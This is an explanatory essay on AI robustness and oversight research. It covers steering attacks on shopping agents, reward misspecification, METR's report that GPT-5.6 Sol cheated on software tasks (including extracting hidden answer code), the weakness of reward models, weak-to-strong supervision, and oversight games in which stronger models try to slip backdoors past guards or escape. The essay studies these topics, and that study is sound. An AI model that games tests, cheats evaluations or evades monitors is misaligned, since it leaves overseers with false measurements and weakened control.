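*AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much ten models' scores dropped when something disturbed their interactions during a task. It reported relative loss, 100 × (C − P)/C, where C is a model's normal score and P is its score under disturbance. Dividing by C keeps a weak model from looking robust just because it had few points to lose. More capable models tended to lose less, but the correlation was weak and not statistically significant on either of two benchmarks. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Comparing individual models is more informative, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash were only one point apart on the capability index, yet on one benchmark one model's relative loss was more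 than ten times the other's.

*CAVEAT* (2026) provides the best recent support for the insufficient-capability explanation. It tested shopping agents in an online shop that steered them away from the best purchase for the user. The table shows how often OpenAI's models still made that purchase.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Best purchase |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | Low | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Low | 11.7% |
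| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Low | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 51.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 90.0% |

Luna, Terra and Sol are successively larger. Gains from one generation to the next are hard to attribute to capability because developers also change their safety training. Reasoning effort is a cleaner comparison because it only changes how long the same network spends thinking, much as extra visits do for KataGo. More reasoning helped Sol a great deal, but GPT-5.5 gained nothing beyond medium effort. Even the better results remained below what the models achieved on the same decisions without steering.

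The figures also come from the same benchmark for every model. As with KataGo's progress against scripted opponents, better results on a fixed test may not carry over to an attack designed for the model. Only a test with steering designed for Sol would show whether its 90 percent is a real gain in worst-case strength.

OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly more robust than Sol to prompt injection and to attempts to talk it out of its safety rules. The tests included attacks from earlier rounds and new automated ones. OpenAI credits new safety training for the improvement, so the result is better evidence that defences can improve than that greater capability alone makes a model more robust.

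These results are consistent with both views. Successive models from one developer have become harder to mislead, but a model's general ability is a poor predictor of whether it is harder to mislead than a rival developer's model.

### When a better optimiser gives a worse result

The insufficient-capability explanation assumes that training rewards what people want. Winning at Go is easy to score, but for most tasks developers have to use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true goal. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied what happens as a system gets better at maximising a flawed proxy.

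They used four simulations: traffic control, the response to a Covid outbreak, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They defined nine flawed rewards across these simulations, trained systems on each, and also scored the systems by the true reward. They mainly varied the number of parameters, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

In one traffic simulation, a few computer-controlled cars have to merge onto a busy highway. The true goal includes short journeys for everyone, but the proxy rewards high average speed. Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If the 2 cars merge and slow everyone to 50 miles an hour, the average is 50. If they stop on the ramp, the other 18 can travel at 60 and the average is 18 × 60 / 20 = 54, so the proxy reward is higher even though two cars never arrive. In the experiment, small networks learned to merge,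 while larger ones learned to stop the cars.

In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the system switched to a different kind of behaviour. Someone watching the smaller networks would have had little warning, because both rewards could look satisfactory until the switch. Pan and colleagues also found that more training, finer control and better information could each lower the true reward in some simulations.

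More capability did not always hurt. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the player for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised their scores, though some systems exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start. The effect of extra capability therefore depends on whether the best way to maximise the proxy also serves the true goal. A weak system may do acceptably because it can't find a harmful shortcut, and in that case its good behaviour won't carry over to systems strong enough to find it.

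Pan and colleagues studied gaps between the measured and the intended result in small networks in simulators, but the same kind of gap has appeared in GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the most capable models of its time. METR found that Sol cheated more often on software tasks than any other public model it had tested in the same general setup. METR defines cheating as any attempt to raise the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibits. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

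This evidence does not establish that cheating rises with capability. METR notes that the wording of prompts and instructions also affects how often a model cheats, and different models have different training. OpenAI reports that Astra, Sol's more capable successor, received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Repeating Pan and colleagues' experiment properly would require training otherwise similar models of different strengths on the same flawed reward, and measuring both that reward and the true reward throughout.

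### Do exploitable reward models matter?

Developers often use another neural network, called a reward model, as the proxy. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers then train the main model to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model has a weakness like KataGo's, training may lead the main model to exploit it instead of giving better answers. Adam Gleave and his colleagues gave this as one reason their Go results matter for AI safety.

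A critic replied in a 2023 online discussion that exploitable reward models are a much smaller problem than they sound. When the main model finds an exploit, people mark down the bad answers, and the reward model learns from the correction. In the critic's view, an exploitable reward model therefore only means that developers need new human judgements more often. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to reduce that need, and the critic expected ordinary experimentation to be enough. The critic also saw no reason why occasionally learning to fool a reward model should do lasting harm to the main model's behaviour.

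Gleave accepted much of this for the standard procedure, in which people keep judging the latest model's answers. He thought that, at worst, training would move from one exploit to the next and produce something useless but probably not very dangerous. He still expected the amount of data to matter. Fixing the weakness might slow the growth in the number of human judgements needed, for instance from exponential to linear, rather than only reduce the number by a constant factor. Some tasks might also need much more data than those where the method is known to work.

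Gleave's more serious objection was that the critic's remedy requires somebody to recognise an exploit once the model has found it. If the work is too complex for people to judge, more human data will not correct the reward model. He suggested that a helper model could learn to answer "I don't know" when an input is suspicious, and that other methods of oversight could handle those cases. He thought this would be hard but probably easier than making a model fully robust.

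Later evidence makes it doubtful that larger reward models alone will solve the problem. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) attacked three reward models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, trained on 26 million comparisons. Inserted sentences fooled the larger models more often, while the middle-sized model was generally the most robust. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and the study didn't measure how many human corrections each would need, which the critic's argument depends on. The Go defences support both sides, since training against a known attack took little compute but new attacks kept appearing. In Go, though, you can always tell from the final score that something went wrong, and the cases that worry Gleave have no such signal.

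### Weak supervisors and strong students

To study supervision by people who can't fully judge a system's work, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the people with a weak model. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, making some mistakes. They then trained a much larger model, the student, on these labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on the correct answers, which gives a ceiling for what it can do. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

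PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct labels instead of the supervisor's flawed ones. The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing as training the smallest.

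Students almost always outperformed their supervisors, by a margin that depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, larger students recovered more of the performance gap, and the largest often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, where the model had to name the best first move, students could recover more than 40 percent of the gap when they were close in size to their supervisors. They recovered almost none of it with the weakest supervisors, and for any given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share. On predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, as a reward model does, students usually recovered only about 10 percent.

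The fall in PGR in chess could occur even if larger students do no worse, because the ceiling rises with the student's size. If a supervisor scores 40 percent, its student 55 and the ceiling is 70, PGR is 15/30, or 50 percent. If a larger student also scores 55 but its ceiling is 90, PGR is 15/50, or 30 percent. A falling PGR still shows that the supervisor's labels draw out a smaller part of what the student could do, which is what matters for someone supervising a much stronger system.

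Two changes helped. One was an extra training term that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent, partly because the student copied fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. The term was less useful, and sometimes harmful, when the two models were close in strength. The other change was to use a chain of intermediate models, each supervising the next, which improved results in chess but brought only small gains on language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

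A researcher who had studied only the language tasks would have concluded that a wider gap is no obstacle, the opposite of what the chess results alone suggest. Burns and colleagues also give two reasons their results may be too optimistic about superhuman models. The student models had been trained on a lot of text by people who could do these tasks well, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to draw out. Future models will also probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so they may copy human errors more readily than these students copied a small model's errors.

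Later work has used the same kind of test. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning when to trust the weak teacher and describes the resulting generalisation in its title as "near-lossless". It tests this on tasks that include chess puzzles, with students that include models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. Even complete success at that size would not show what happens with much stronger models.

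### Oversight as a game with ratings

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how well supervision will work as the gap between the supervising model and the supervised one grows. They treat supervision as a contest between a guard, the weaker model that supervises, and a "Houdini", the stronger model that tries to get past it. Each model has one rating as a guard, E_G, and another as a Houdini, E_H. The Elo formula converts the difference between the guard's E_G and the Houdini's E_H (E_G − E_H) into the guard's chance of success.

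They then relate each of these ratings to the model's general ability g, for which they use its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on models' answers. Below some threshold g₁ the model can't play the game at all, and above a second threshold g₂ further ability makes no difference. In between, the rating rises in a straight line:

E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁), for g₁ < g < g₂

A steep slope α means general ability helps a lot in that role. The expected pattern appeared in a simple counting game with a known perfect strategy, though the weaker models fit it less well.

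Engels and colleagues fitted these lines for four more realistic games. They also considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next, and so on. If every step has to succeed, the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step:

P(n) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. Suppose both slopes are 1 and a guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general ability. If the general gap is 400 points, one step succeeds half the time. With two steps of 200 points, each succeeds 76 percent of the time and both succeed 58 percent of the time. A third step slightly lowers the overall chance of success. At a gap of 800 points, four steps work best, and the overall chance falls to 33 percent. Without the guard's initial advantage, one step is best even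 for a 400-point gap, and it succeeds only 9 percent of the time.

The table gives the estimates for the four games at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps.

| Game | Guard's job | Who gains more from general ability | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent among the players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard | 51.7% |
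| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden function in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would already succeed half the time. The estimates generally fall further as the gap grows. Mafia and Wargames show that a guard that gains more from general ability can still be in a poor position, because the Houdini may start well ahead.

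Extrapolating these lines to superhuman models would be risky. The estimates assume that the lines don't level off, and the slopes may reflect skills that stop mattering. In Backdoor Code, for instance, more capable Houdinis did better because more of their programs worked, but their working programs were no better at deceiving the guard. Once nearly all the programs work, the Houdini's line might flatten.

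The estimates may also be too favourable to the guard, because these Houdinis only followed instructions in a prompt and none had trained against a particular guard. A Houdini trained that way, as KataGo's adversary was, might win far more often than its rating predicts. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that using models trained to deceive would make the test more realistic, but they could not retrain many of the models they used.

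### A measurement that stopped giving a clear answer

Methods for measuring AI systems also have to work on stronger systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. For the earlier model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

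In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made the result depend on how the testers scored it.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The highest estimate of Sol's ability is at least 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the standard method puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But a model that cheats on a task might be able to do it honestly, so counting cheating as failure can understate its ability. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative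 long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models, but based this on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication, which METR says did not change its conclusions. The method depended on the assumption that a high score meant the model had done the task, which was roughly true while cheating was rare. Adding longer tasks extends the scale but doesn't make that assumption more accurate.

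METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It added that a sharp drop in such behaviour in future models could be worrying, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than Sol's, which makes the fall in flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret.
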